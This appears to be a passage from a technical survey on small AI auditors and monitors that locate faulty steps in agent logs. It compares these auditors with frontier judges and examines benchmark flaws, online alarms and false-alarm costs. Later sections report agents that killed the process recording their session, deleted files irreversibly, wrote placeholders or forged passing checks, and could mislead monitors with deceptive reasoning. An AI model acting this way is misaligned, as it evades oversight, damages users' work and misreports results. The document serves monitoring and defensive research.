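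With DeepSeek-8B, SOAP's accuracy on the short Who&When logs fell from 45.5% to 39.7% when it learned its directions from the long logs instead of the short ones. Even then, its developers chose the settings using labels from half of the short logs, so they did not test SOAP on a task without any labels. A developer with a new agent would probably have to label at least a few dozen failures before relying on SOAP.

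## Whether small auditors win a fair comparison

Small auditors are cheap to run, but only thin evidence supports their developers' frequent reports that they beat much larger general models. TrajAD tested no frontier models, and Scout's results section compares it with frontier models only at choosing the best of several runs. In its 2025 comparison, AgenTracer-8B roughly matched the best frontier model at finding the faulty step, but newer models now score higher.

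A claim that a small auditor beats a frontier model should pass these checks:

- The comparison includes current frontier models.
- Both sides read the same logs and get the same information, such as the correct answer to the task.
- The judge has a prompt that suits it, and the scoring program reads its answers properly.
- Both sides have the same chance to learn how the annotators label faults.
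- The auditor keeps its lead on agents and tasks that were not in its training data.
- No simple rule, such as one based on position or length, scores nearly as well.
- The lead is too large to be chance, and it still matters in use after counting the costs.

TrajAD fails the first check because it was compared only with small untrained models. A frontier model might do better or worse than TrajAD on the same logs.

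### Who&When in 2025 and 2026

The table compares AgenTracer-8B with newer models on Who&When. The newer models' scores on 126 short logs come from CatchBench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, and those on 63 short and 28 long logs come from Zheng, Wu and colleagues. A range covers repeated runs of the same model.

| Auditor | Short logs | Long logs | Correct answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer-8B | 37.3% of 126 | 20.7% of 58 | no |
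| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% of 126 | 19.0% of 58 | no |
| GPT-oss-20B | 33.3% of 126 | not tested | unclear |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.9–45.2% of 126 | not tested | unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.9% of 126; 50.8% of 63 | 25.0% of 28 | unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% of 63 | 35.7% of 28 | unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.2–50.0% of 126 | not tested | unclear |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% of 63 | 28.6% of 28 | unclear |
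| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.1% of 126; 46.0% of 63 | 39.3% of 28 | unclear |
| Claude Opus 5 | 45.2–47.6% of 126; 50.8% of 63 | 35.7% of 28 | unclear |
| Linear probe on Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.6% of 63 | 28.6% of 28 | unclear |

AgenTracer-8B has lost the small lead it had in 2025. It led by one log out of 58 on the long logs then, while Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly ahead on the short ones. All the 2026 frontier models in the table score higher than AgenTracer-8B on every set they were tested on.

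The size of the newer judges' lead is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.9% in one test and 50.8% in the other, so the choice of logs and prompt alone may move a score by eight points, which is as large as the gap between AgenTracer-8B and GPT-5.5. Giving a judge the correct answer could matter even more, because it raised GPT-4o's score by ten points when the model read short logs step by step. If the newer judges were given the answer, that could account for most of their lead.

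The newer judges were also at a disadvantage because CatchBench cut each step to 1,500 characters, which shortened 268 of the 1,099 steps and affected 108 of the 126 logs. AgenTracer-8B found 47 of these faults and GPT-5.5 up to 57, but with so few logs the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points either way. Running AgenTracer-8B on CatchBench's version of the logs would give a much better answer. Zhao and colleagues have published their judges' predictions, so the results could be compared log by log.

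### A band of eight judges

CatchBench's leaderboard for locating faults includes eleven general models, eight of which are in a band that starts at 33.3%. GPT-5.5 is at the top of this band, which also includes Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1, a Gemini model, Qwen3-32B, GPT-oss-20B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Zhao and colleagues compared all 28 pairs within the band. The 95% range for the difference excluded zero in only three, where GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini, GPT-oss-20B and Llama. These ranges aren't adjusted for the number of comparisons, and about one of the 28 pairs would look different by chance even if all eight judges were equally good. The board therefore doesn't establish which judge is best.

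Scores also hide some instability. Two runs of Claude Opus 5 both scored 45.2%, yet they named different steps in nine of the logs.

The board includes no trained language-model auditors, so it can't be used to compare them directly with frontier models. But it does include GPT-oss-20B, which is a better baseline for AgenTracer-8B than Qwen3-8B, the untrained model AgenTracer-8B was built on. Training raised Qwen3-8B from 7 correct answers to 47 on these logs, while GPT-oss-20B got 42 without training as an auditor. Some of AgenTracer's gain may therefore be a basic ability to do the task, which some newer open models already have.

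One entrant did learn from labelled faults: a ranker that uses features of how each step was executed and contains no language model. It put the faulty step first in 21.1% of logs, less than half as often as GPT-5.5. But it put the faulty step in its top three in 61.4% of logs, compared with 66.7% for GPT-5.5 and 76% to 79% for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. A developer who only needs a shortlist could therefore get a fairly good one at almost no cost. Part of the ranker's top-three score comes from the logs being short, since ranking steps by position alone puts the faulty one in the top three 51.6% of the time.

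### The advantage of having the labels

AgenTracer-8B had its largest leads over Claude Sonnet 4, of 5.8 to 11.6 points, on logs from its developers' own collection. The labels on those logs came from the same procedures as the labels in its training data. On Who&When, where people made the labels, it ranged from 1.5 points behind to 1.7 points ahead. It may have learned how those procedures choose the faulty step, or where the agent systems in that collection tend to fail, and neither would help much on Who&When.

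CatchBench includes an extreme case of this advantage. One of its tasks is to spot tools that an agent has permission to use but doesn't need. For three of the six data sources, two language models made the labels, and a tool counted as unneeded only if both flagged it. Zhao and colleagues then scored these two models as auditors. The models reached F1 scores of 0.955 and 0.824, while a third model that had no part in the labelling reached 0.703. The two labelling models could not miss an unneeded tool, because both had already flagged every tool that was labelled unneeded.

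A trained auditor has a weaker advantage in the same direction. Scout learned from about 1,900 logs with TRAVERSE labels, while the frontier judges had only written instructions. Rahman and colleagues conclude that locating failures is a learnable skill that doesn't come from scale. The comparison can support the claim that the skill is learnable, if the missing step accuracies confirm it, but showing that it doesn't come from scale would require training a larger model on the same labels.

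The small models that score closest to the 2026 judges on Who&When also used labels from that benchmark. The linear probe in the table was trained directly on them, and SOAP, which scores about the same as the newest frontier models, used some of them to choose its settings.

A developer can make the comparison fairer by fine-tuning a larger model on the same labels as the small auditor, or by putting some labelled logs into the judge's prompt as examples. Examples are easier to try but make every call more expensive. GPT-4o used about 17,000 tokens to process one long Who&When log, so ten examples of that length would add roughly 170,000 tokens to each call. A fine-tuned auditor doesn't need its training examples in the prompt.

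The uneven comparison can still be relevant to a developer choosing a tool. Someone with a thousand labelled logs from their own agents may be able to train a small model but not a frontier one. In that case, it is reasonable to compare the trained small model with a prompted frontier model. The result doesn't apply to a developer who has no labels.

### Giving the judge a fair chance

A small auditor can look much better than it is when the model it is compared with gets a weak prompt. On the 126 short logs, Qwen3-32B found 34.9% of the faults when it read the whole log at once and 12.7% with a binary search, which is close to random guessing. AgenTracer-8B would beat it by 2 points if it read the whole log and by 25 if it used the binary search.

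Errors in the scoring program can do the same. In an earlier version of CatchBench, a general model did no better than simple rules at spotting unneeded tools, with an F1 of 0.659. Zhao and colleagues then found that their program had rejected five of the model's 1,187 answers because some tool names didn't match exactly. Some had an extra space, and in one answer the model had corrected a spelling mistake. One of the five concerned a server with 622 tools, so rejecting it added 337 misses. Excluding all five from the scoring raised the F1 to 0.695, clearly above the rules.

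The GPT models did worse than random guessing in the main OAT test. When a frontier model scores that low, researchers should read its raw answers before reporting that a small auditor beat it.

### Unfamiliar tasks

A specialised auditor usually does worse on kinds of work it wasn't trained on. TrajAD's joint exact match, for instance, fell by about 14 points in the area left out of its training.

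Science is the unfamiliar area for Scout. Rahman and colleagues report that using Scout to choose among 16 attempts at each task raised success on BixBench, a set of biological data analysis tasks, from 50.1% to 53.2%. This suggests that some of the skill transfers, but three points is a modest gain with 16 attempts to choose from. They also write that Scout beat every frontier model at this, but their results table covers only the terminal and software engineering benchmarks, so the size of its lead on science is unknown.

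### Shortcuts that explain a score

An auditor can score well by picking up on a pattern in how researchers built the data. In one of CatchBench's six sources of agent permissions, the tool the task needs always comes first in the list. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest finds all 510 unneeded tools with no false alarms, without reading any of their names. On two other sources, the same rule has F1 scores of 0.446 and 0.106. A high average over all six sources would have hidden the problem.

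Length is a less obvious shortcut. Zhao and colleagues tested whether information on how steps depend on each other helps predict which runs failed. On 376 software engineering runs, adding this information to a simple model based on run size raised AUROC by 0.147. But failed runs in this set tend to be shorter, and the simple model treated the effect of size as linear. When the researchers let that effect follow a curve, the gain disappeared (−0.005, 95% range −0.026 to +0.015). On a set of customer service runs, a gain of about 0.045 remained.

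The matching check for a trained auditor is to compare it with a classifier given only position, length and agent name. The probe study lacked this control.

### Five tests for planted faults

Planted faults need more checks because planting them can leave traces. Zhao and colleagues set five tests that a collection of planted faults must pass before scores on it count as evidence. They applied the tests to two collections of their own, and neither passed.

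| Test | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Each fault matches a documented kind of agent failure | pass | undetermined |
| No rule that looks only for traces of the planting finds the faults | fail | undetermined |
| Faulty logs resemble sound ones overall | undetermined | undetermined |
| The labels don't depend on any detector | pass | pass |
| People confirm that the faults are real, and the links between steps are recorded rather than inferred | not met | not met |

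The first collection uses 188 successful software engineering runs, with a map of which earlier step each step depends on. The researchers planted faults by changing the map. In some runs they linked a step to an outdated version of a file, and in others they removed a step's link, as if the agent had acted without looking.

The problem is that the planted faults break the rule the program uses to draw the map. The program always links a step to the most recent earlier step that used the same file. In the invented log, step 9 runs totals.py, which the agent last changed at step 8, so the map links step 9 to step 8. A planted fault might link step 9 to step 5 instead, where the agent first wrote the script. A link to an older step, or a missing link, can only come from the planting. A rule that checks for this found all 188 planted faults and flagged none of the 188 original runs.

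For the second collection, the researchers instead changed a value in one of the agent's actions, for example by swapping an identifier for a real one from another run. They then redrew the map from the changed log, which removes the telltale link. Six simple rules for detecting other traces scored close to chance on 614 pairs of faulty and original runs.

This apparent pass is uncertain because the researchers had shown for only three of the six rules that they would notice a trace if there was one. They had also adjusted their method while looking at these same checks. The 660 runs contained only 16 places suitable for faults involving outdated values. Zhao and colleagues therefore use scores on both collections to study how detectors work, not to judge how good they are.

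TrajAD's data would pass the fourth test, because its labels come from the procedure that planted the errors, but whether it would pass the second is still unknown. The obvious rule to try would look only for the change in writing style at the planted error.

### Choosing among several runs

An auditor can be useful even if its step accuracy is unknown. For example, an agent can attempt a task several times, and the attempt that the auditor rates highest is kept. Rahman and colleagues tested Scout and two Gemini models this way on the same attempts. The table also gives the success rates of three agents with a single attempt. The numbers of tasks were calculated from the percentages.

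| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Scout chooses | 90.2% (80 or 81) | 78.0% (390) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3% (75) | 75.8% (379) |
| Gemini 3 Flash chooses | 80.9% (72) | 77.4% (387) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | 81.8% (about 73) | 75.6% (378) |
| GPT-5.4, one attempt | 81.8% (about 73) | 76.2% (381) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, one attempt | 67.4% (60) | 76.8% (384) |

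Scout's lead over the better Gemini model is five or six tasks on Terminal-Bench and three on SWE-bench Verified. (90.2% isn't a whole number of tasks out of 89, so it may be an average.)

Leads of this size could easily be chance. The comparison depends only on tasks where the two models chose attempts with different results. Suppose Scout succeeded on five Terminal-Bench tasks where Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, and Gemini succeeded on none where Scout failed. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven 6% of the time. If Scout instead won eight such tasks and lost three, which is also a lead of five, the probability would be 23%. For a lead of three tasks on SWE-bench Verified, it is at least 25%.

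The comparison also depends on which frontier models it includes. The table has only two as choosers, both from Google, and each did worse than the other on one of the benchmarks. It doesn't include GPT-5.5, which had the highest F1 for detecting failed software engineering runs on TRAVERSE.

Scout may also have had an advantage on these tasks because it trained on logs from earlier attempts at Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench tasks. Rahman and colleagues describe removing overlap between training and test data for the locating test, but not for this one. If Scout saw labelled attempts at the same tasks, it may have learned which solutions work.

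Choosing a good attempt doesn't require finding the faulty step either. The auditor only has to rate successful attempts higher than failed ones, which it could do from the last few steps if the agent ran tests. A good result here is therefore evidence that the auditor can detect a failed attempt, but not that it can locate the faulty step.

The gain is still useful if it holds up. Going from 82% to 90% on Terminal-Bench would remove almost half of the failures. But the agent has to attempt each task five times instead of once (about three times on SWE-bench Verified), so most of the extra compute goes to running the agent, whichever auditor chooses among the attempts.

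### What an audit costs

A small model is much cheaper per log. OAT, for example, needed about a second at most, while GPT-5 took 40. The saving has to pay for the labels, though, and the number of logs it takes to do so is

N = F / (c₁ − c₂)

where F is the cost of making the labels and training the auditor, c₁ is the frontier judge's cost per log and c₂ is the small auditor's.

Having experts label as many logs as Scout trained on would take roughly 870 hours and cost $43,500 at $50 an hour. If the frontier judge costs 50 cents per log and the small auditor one cent, the savings would cover the labelling cost after about 89,000 logs. That would take three months for a company that audits 1,000 runs a day, but 85 years for a team that looks into 20 failures a week. Labels from a program are cheaper, but the program has to rerun the agents many times.

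Higher accuracy can be worth more than the money saved by using a small auditor. At the same hourly rate, half an hour of searching for a fault by hand costs $25. If a correct answer saves the whole search, each extra percentage point of step accuracy is worth 25 cents per failed run, so a frontier judge that is two points more accurate would justify its price of 50 cents. For failures that a developer will investigate anyway, the more accurate auditor is usually the better choice, whatever its size. The small auditor's low cost matters most for checking large numbers of runs that nobody would otherwise read.

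A cheap auditor also saves little if an expensive model still does most of the auditing. One researcher found this in a small, informal experiment with AuditBench, a benchmark from Anthropic researchers. In AuditBench, an investigating agent has to identify each test model's hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations. The researcher ran the agent on a Claude Sonnet model and gave it an extra tool, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to score replies for signs of misalignment.

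The agent used the tool in every investigation, about seven times on average, mostly to check a suspicion it already had. Its investigations didn't get shorter. The Sonnet model accounted for 97% to 99% of the cost and the small model for about 0.02% at most. When the instructions required the agent to use the tool early, investigations became longer and cost 17% more.

The tool didn't reliably improve the results either. The success rate seemed to rise from 48% to 60% at first, but the overall gain disappeared with more runs. In the larger sample, the tool helped the agent identify one behaviour it often missed alone, but made it worse at identifying another it usually found alone. Both behaviours were in the small model's training data. The tool made no clear difference for two behaviours that weren't. Identifying a hidden behaviour is a different task from finding a faulty step, but in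 both, a small auditor would lower the total cost only if it shortened the expensive model's work or replaced that model in some cases.

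## Running an auditor beside live agents

Most of the tests so far used finished logs, and many of those logs came only from failed runs. In contrast, when a team runs agents every day, most of the runs are probably sound, and nobody knows yet which ones aren't. The team's software records each run and checks the log automatically. An alarm only helps if someone can act on it, so when a check raises one, a person or a program has to decide whether to let the agent continue, stop it or return it to an earlier state.

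### Recording the run

Monitoring software usually records a run as a trace made up of spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a model call or a command, and records when it began and ended, whether it succeeded and which other span started it. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for traces, includes conventions for generative AI that let different tools use the same names for the same operations. Review tools typically display the spans as a tree or a timeline and let developers filter them, for example by error or duration.

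This kind of filter shows where the software failed, which may not be where the agent went wrong. In the invented log, only the span for step 7 would record an error, because totals.py stopped there. Step 3, where the agent misread the dates, and step 8, where it hid the error message, would both appear as successful file saves. To find the mistake in step 3, a person or an auditor has to read the text inside the spans.

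The recording software has to keep prompts and results, because auditors did much worse without them in the TraceElephant tests. Developers may prefer to leave them out because they take up space and can contain private data. The team should also store the log where the agent can't reach it. Rahman and colleagues found an agent that killed the process recording its own session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

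### Rules first, then a model

The cheapest automatic check is a set of fixed rules. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, compared rules with language models on a simulated customer service desk, where a script handles refund requests correctly in six steps. Mohammadi planted one fault at a time in the script's runs and reran the remaining actions. The test set has 100 fault-free logs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types.

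Eight rules check things like whether the refund matches the authorised amount. The table compares these rules with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which either checked every step or was given only the customer's request and the final reply.

| Planted fault | Rules | 14B model, every step | 14B model, reply only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the refund policy | 0% | 100% | 34% |
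| Looks up the policy for an invented product | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Pays a refund without checking eligibility | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Stops before finishing | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 18% | 50% |
| Sound runs flagged | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The rules found every fault of four types and none of the other two, because no rule covers the order of the lookups or the wording of the reply. Together, the rules and the step-checking model found 259 of the 300 faults. The model alone found 257, so the rules added little here except speed. They took almost no time, while the model took about ten seconds per log. But they wouldn't save the model much time, since most live runs would pass the rules and the model would still have to read their logs.

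Neither check reliably catches invented promises. In one reply, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the log. The model reviewed all six steps, found the procedure correct and called the run sound with a confidence of 0.92. Of the four invented sentences, it caught one in 8 of 8 logs and the other three in only 1 of 42. A separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the log might help, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

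The reply-only results show why recall can mislead. For the first four fault types, the reply in the faulty run is identical to the reply in the original sound run, so the reply-only model could not detect the fault. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, but it flagged the originals just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the share of originals that the auditor flags from the share of faulty copies it flags. For these four types, the difference is zero for the reply-only model and 100 percentage points for the step-checking model.

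A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 logs, including all 100 sound ones, so it would not be useful as a monitor despite its 99% recall. It named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it could be of some use on runs already known to have failed. Mohammadi tried only one prompt with it, and a different prompt might do better.

Results on planted faults may not carry over to real ones. Mohammadi also had the Qwen model act as the agent in 60 runs. The rules and an outcome check found 13 bad runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking model caught 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. All seven it missed ended with a reply that read like a proper resolution, which the planted stops never did.

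Stricter rules can also work well on a script but badly on a real agent. A rule requiring the exact order of the script's actions caught all 50 wrong lookups without flagging any sound logs. On the real agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the other rules. Some of those flags were probably justified, since 17 of the 47 runs handed a case to a human without checking eligibility, but others were for harmless repetitions.

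### Auditing before the run ends

An online auditor reads the log while the agent is still working. After each step, it must either let the run continue or raise an alarm, based only on the log so far. In the invented log, it should let the agent continue after steps 1 and 2 and raise an alarm after step 3. It has to do this before the error message appears at step 7, and without evidence of whether the agent would have corrected itself.

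Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters for this task. They collected 1,158 sound runs and 1,114 faulty ones from agents working on mathematics, programming and research questions. The runs averaged 11.5 steps. The researchers planted about two thirds of the faults. For the natural failures, GPT-5.4 proposed a decisive error five times per run and checked each candidate three times. The researchers kept a label only if at least two of the checks fully supported it.

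The training has two stages. The first uses pairs of prefixes that differ by one step. For the invented log, one prefix would end at step 2, where the right verdict is to continue, and the other at step 3, where the right verdict is an alarm that names step 3 and the planning agent. Training lowers the loss

L = −log σ(βΔ)

Δ = log [π(v* | x) / π_ref(v* | x)] − log [π(v | x) / π_ref(v | x)]

where x is the prefix, v* the right verdict, v a wrong one, π the model in training, π_ref the original model, β a constant and σ the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If training raises the probability of the right verdict from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers that of the wrong one from 0.6 to 0.4, Δ rises from 0 to 0.81 and the loss falls. Because the two prefixes are nearly identical, the model can only get both right by reacting to the last step.

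The second stage uses GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind AgenTracer and Scout. The auditor receives a reward of 1 for letting a sound prefix continue and −1 for a false alarm or a missed fault. For an alarm on a faulty prefix, it receives up to 1, depending on how close the step it names is to the faulty one and whether it names the right agent. Exact-step F1, the study's main score, was 21% for the untrained model, 36% after the first stage alone, 50% after the second alone and 66% after both.

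### What the online auditor achieved

The test set has 163 faulty runs and 169 sound ones. To avoid leaks between training and test data, the researchers kept each sound run and its faulty copies on the same side of the split. The second column is calculated from the published scores.

| Auditor | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty step named | Sound runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 125 of 163 | 97 (59.5%) | 4 of 169 (2.4%) |
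| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 142 of 163 | 88 (54.0%) | 73 of 169 (43.2%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 144 of 163 | 62 (38.0%) | 145 of 169 (85.8%) |

The small auditor's main advantage is that it rarely raises a false alarm. It identified the faulty step in only nine more runs than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's headline result is a lead of 19.9 points in exact-step F1. The paper defines this score over faulty runs only, but the published values are consistent only if false alarms on sound runs also count. Those false alarms account for about half of the lead.

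The very low false-alarm rate may not hold in live use. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues removed every successful run that contained a tool error or a step that a GPT-5.4 judge marked as straying from its goal, so the remaining sound runs are cleaner than ordinary ones. In TRAVERSE, 44% of solved software engineering runs contained a mistake.

Longer runs also give an auditor more chances to raise a false alarm. If the checks are independent, a false-alarm rate of 2.4% over 11.5 checks works out to about 0.2% per check. At that rate, an auditor would interrupt about 6% of sound 28-step runs and about 19% of sound 100-step runs.

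The auditor's lead in exact-step F1 was also largest where most of the faults were planted. It led by 30 points on programming, where all the faults were planted, by 27 on mathematics, where most were planted, and by 7 on the research tasks, where most of the failures were natural. The auditor may have learned to recognise planted faults in particular.

On Who&When, which tests whether the skill carries over to other agents, AgentForesight-7B had a step accuracy of 57.7% and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 37.2%. The two percentages can't come from the same number of logs. The simplest counts that fit are 15 of 26 and 16 of 43, so each score probably covers only the logs in which that auditor raised an alarm. If so, the small auditor found about as many faulty steps as the larger model but raised fewer alarms. The comparison also left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.5.

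Speed is a clearer advantage. AgentForesight-7B needed about one second per check on a high-end graphics processor, while DeepSeek V4 Pro needed 26 seconds through its online service. Over a run of 11 or 12 steps, the checks would take about 12 seconds and five minutes respectively. Five minutes may be too long if the agent has to wait for each verdict. If it doesn't wait, the agent may have taken several more steps by the time the auditor flags an error.

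An auditor running beside a live agent can't see the next step, so it can raise an alarm over a mistake the agent is about to correct. In one case, an agent checking an algebra problem first recorded that the answer was wrong, then reworked it and confirmed that it was right. AgentForesight-7B raised an alarm before the correction. Waiting one more step would have prevented the false alarm, but the same delay would let a real mistake go one step further.

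### How early a failure shows

A monitor could also try to predict that a run will fail, without locating the faulty step. Zhao and colleagues tested this in CatchBench with detectors that use no language model, only measurable features of a run, such as its size and how its steps depend on each other. The detectors scored each run after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its steps. The table gives the AUROC of the best one on SWE-Gym (376 software engineering runs) and tau-bench (660 customer service runs).

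| Part of the run seen | SWE-Gym | tau-bench |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.813 | 0.642 |
| 50% | 0.816 | 0.628 |
| 75% | 0.826 | 0.644 |
| 100% | 0.819 | 0.665 |

The detectors' scores, averaged over the four points, ranged from 0.534 to 0.818 on SWE-Gym and from 0.541 to 0.645 on tau-bench. Guessing would score 0.5. On tau-bench, no detector reached the researchers' threshold of 0.70 at any point, even when given the whole run.

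A live monitor couldn't reproduce the apparent early warning in the SWE-Gym result this way, because nobody knows how long a run will be while the agent is still working. The first quarter of a 40-step run has ten steps and the first quarter of an 80-step run has twenty, so the size of the prefix reveals the final length of the run. Failed runs in this collection tend to be shorter, and a model that used prefix size alone scored 0.794 at the first quarter. A fairer test would compare all runs after the same number of steps, say ten.

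### How many alarms are right

Whether a person can rely on an alarm depends on how common faults are. If p is the share of runs that are faulty, r the auditor's recall and f its false-alarm rate on sound runs, then

share of alarms that are right = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

On TRAVERSE's software engineering runs, for example, GPT-5.5 had a recall of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 55%. Even so, 61% of its alarms were right, because about half of the runs were faulty.

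Suppose a team has 10,000 runs, 5% of them faulty. GPT-5.5 would catch about 410 of the 500 faulty runs and wrongly flag about 5,200 of the 9,500 sound ones, so only 7% of its alarms would be right. The table repeats the calculation for other auditors, using each one's rates from its own test.

| Auditor and test | Faulty runs caught | Sound runs flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
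| GPT-5.5, TRAVERSE | 410 of 500 | 5,202 of 9,500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TRAVERSE | 158 of 500 | 1,616 of 9,500 | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentForesight's test | 436 of 500 | 4,104 of 9,500 | 10% |
| AgentForesight-7B, AgentForesight's test | 383 of 500 | 225 of 9,500 | 63% |

The two tests differ too much to compare auditors across them. AgentForesight-7B's 63% is also uncertain because it depends on only four false alarms. Its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 6%, so between 86% and 40% of its alarms would be right, and those percentages don't account for its unusually clean test runs. The 14B model in Mohammadi's test flagged none of 100 sound runs, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, in which case only 55% of its alarms would be right.

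With GPT-5.5 as the auditor, reviewers would have to check about 5,600 flagged runs, or around 157,000 steps at an average of 28 steps per run. If each run took half an hour, as the failures in Who&When did, this would take 2,800 hours, or almost seven hours per faulty run found. Checking runs at random would take ten hours per faulty run found, so GPT-5.5's flags would save reviewers only about a third of their time. With Claude Opus 4.6, reviewers would spend between five and six hours per faulty run found, but the auditor would miss 342 of the 500 faulty runs.

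GPT-5.5 would need a false-alarm rate of about 4% for half of its alarms to be right at the same recall. Even if its errors were independent each time, asking it twice and keeping only the runs it flags both times would make only about 11% of its alarms right, and would reduce the number of faulty runs it catches from 410 to 336.

Repeated answers from the same model are usually not independent either. Mohammadi took a majority vote of three answers from the 14B model, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three answers flagged the run. A second check is more likely to help if it works differently from the first, for example if it is a rule or a model trained on other data.

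A team should measure these rates on its own runs, and again when the software changes. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test with a newer version of the program that runs the model, the same model and prompt flagged 23 of the 100 sound runs instead of 33. Reviewers also need to read a random sample of the runs the auditor didn't flag, to find out what it misses. In the GPT-5.5 example, about 2% of those runs would be faulty, so a sample of 100 would contain about two faulty runs.

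### After an alarm

At GPT-5.5's rates, an auditor raises almost 13 false alarms for every correct one, so stopping the agent automatically is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping a faulty run is at least 13 times the harm of interrupting a sound one. A milder response needs less certainty. For instance, the harness could ask the agent to compare its date format with the README before continuing, which does little harm if the format was right.

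If the alarm is credible, the harness can return the agent to the state before the faulty step. To do this, it needs copies of the files and databases from that point, because the log only describes them. It also needs the right step. In the invented log, for example, returning to the state before step 7 would keep the wrong note and the wrong script. Restarting the task avoids this problem but discards good work, and the restart experiments in an earlier section showed that it helps only at some points in a run.

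AgentForesight-7B checks a step after the agent has carried it out, so its alarm can prevent the next step but not the faulty one. A rollback can't undo some actions, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. The harness needs to check these actions after the agent proposes them and before the software executes them.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured how accurate the alarms were but did not test whether acting on them helped the agents finish more tasks. This could be tested directly by running the same tasks with and without the auditor and comparing success rates, cost and damage.

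### Dangerous actions in successful runs

Live auditing can also find problems that don't show in the final result. Of the 65 unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found, none was necessary for the task and 75% were irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent did not acknowledge any risk. Many of the actions came late in long runs, when the agent was short of space or other resources and deleted files to keep going.

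A search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so simple rules are a weak defence. An auditor that looks only for mistakes isn't enough either, because more than half of the unsafe actions were on steps that the annotators had labelled correct. A team that cares about damage therefore needs a separate check for unsafe actions. Rahman and colleagues' judges assessed whether each suspicious action was necessary, whether it could be undone and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk.

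Some agents also faked success, for example by writing a placeholder instead of a solution or forging a passing check. This happened most often on open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic test to expose it. An auditor can catch such cases if the log shows what the agent did. But an agent that is trying to avoid detection may also write misleading thoughts and choose actions that look harmless.
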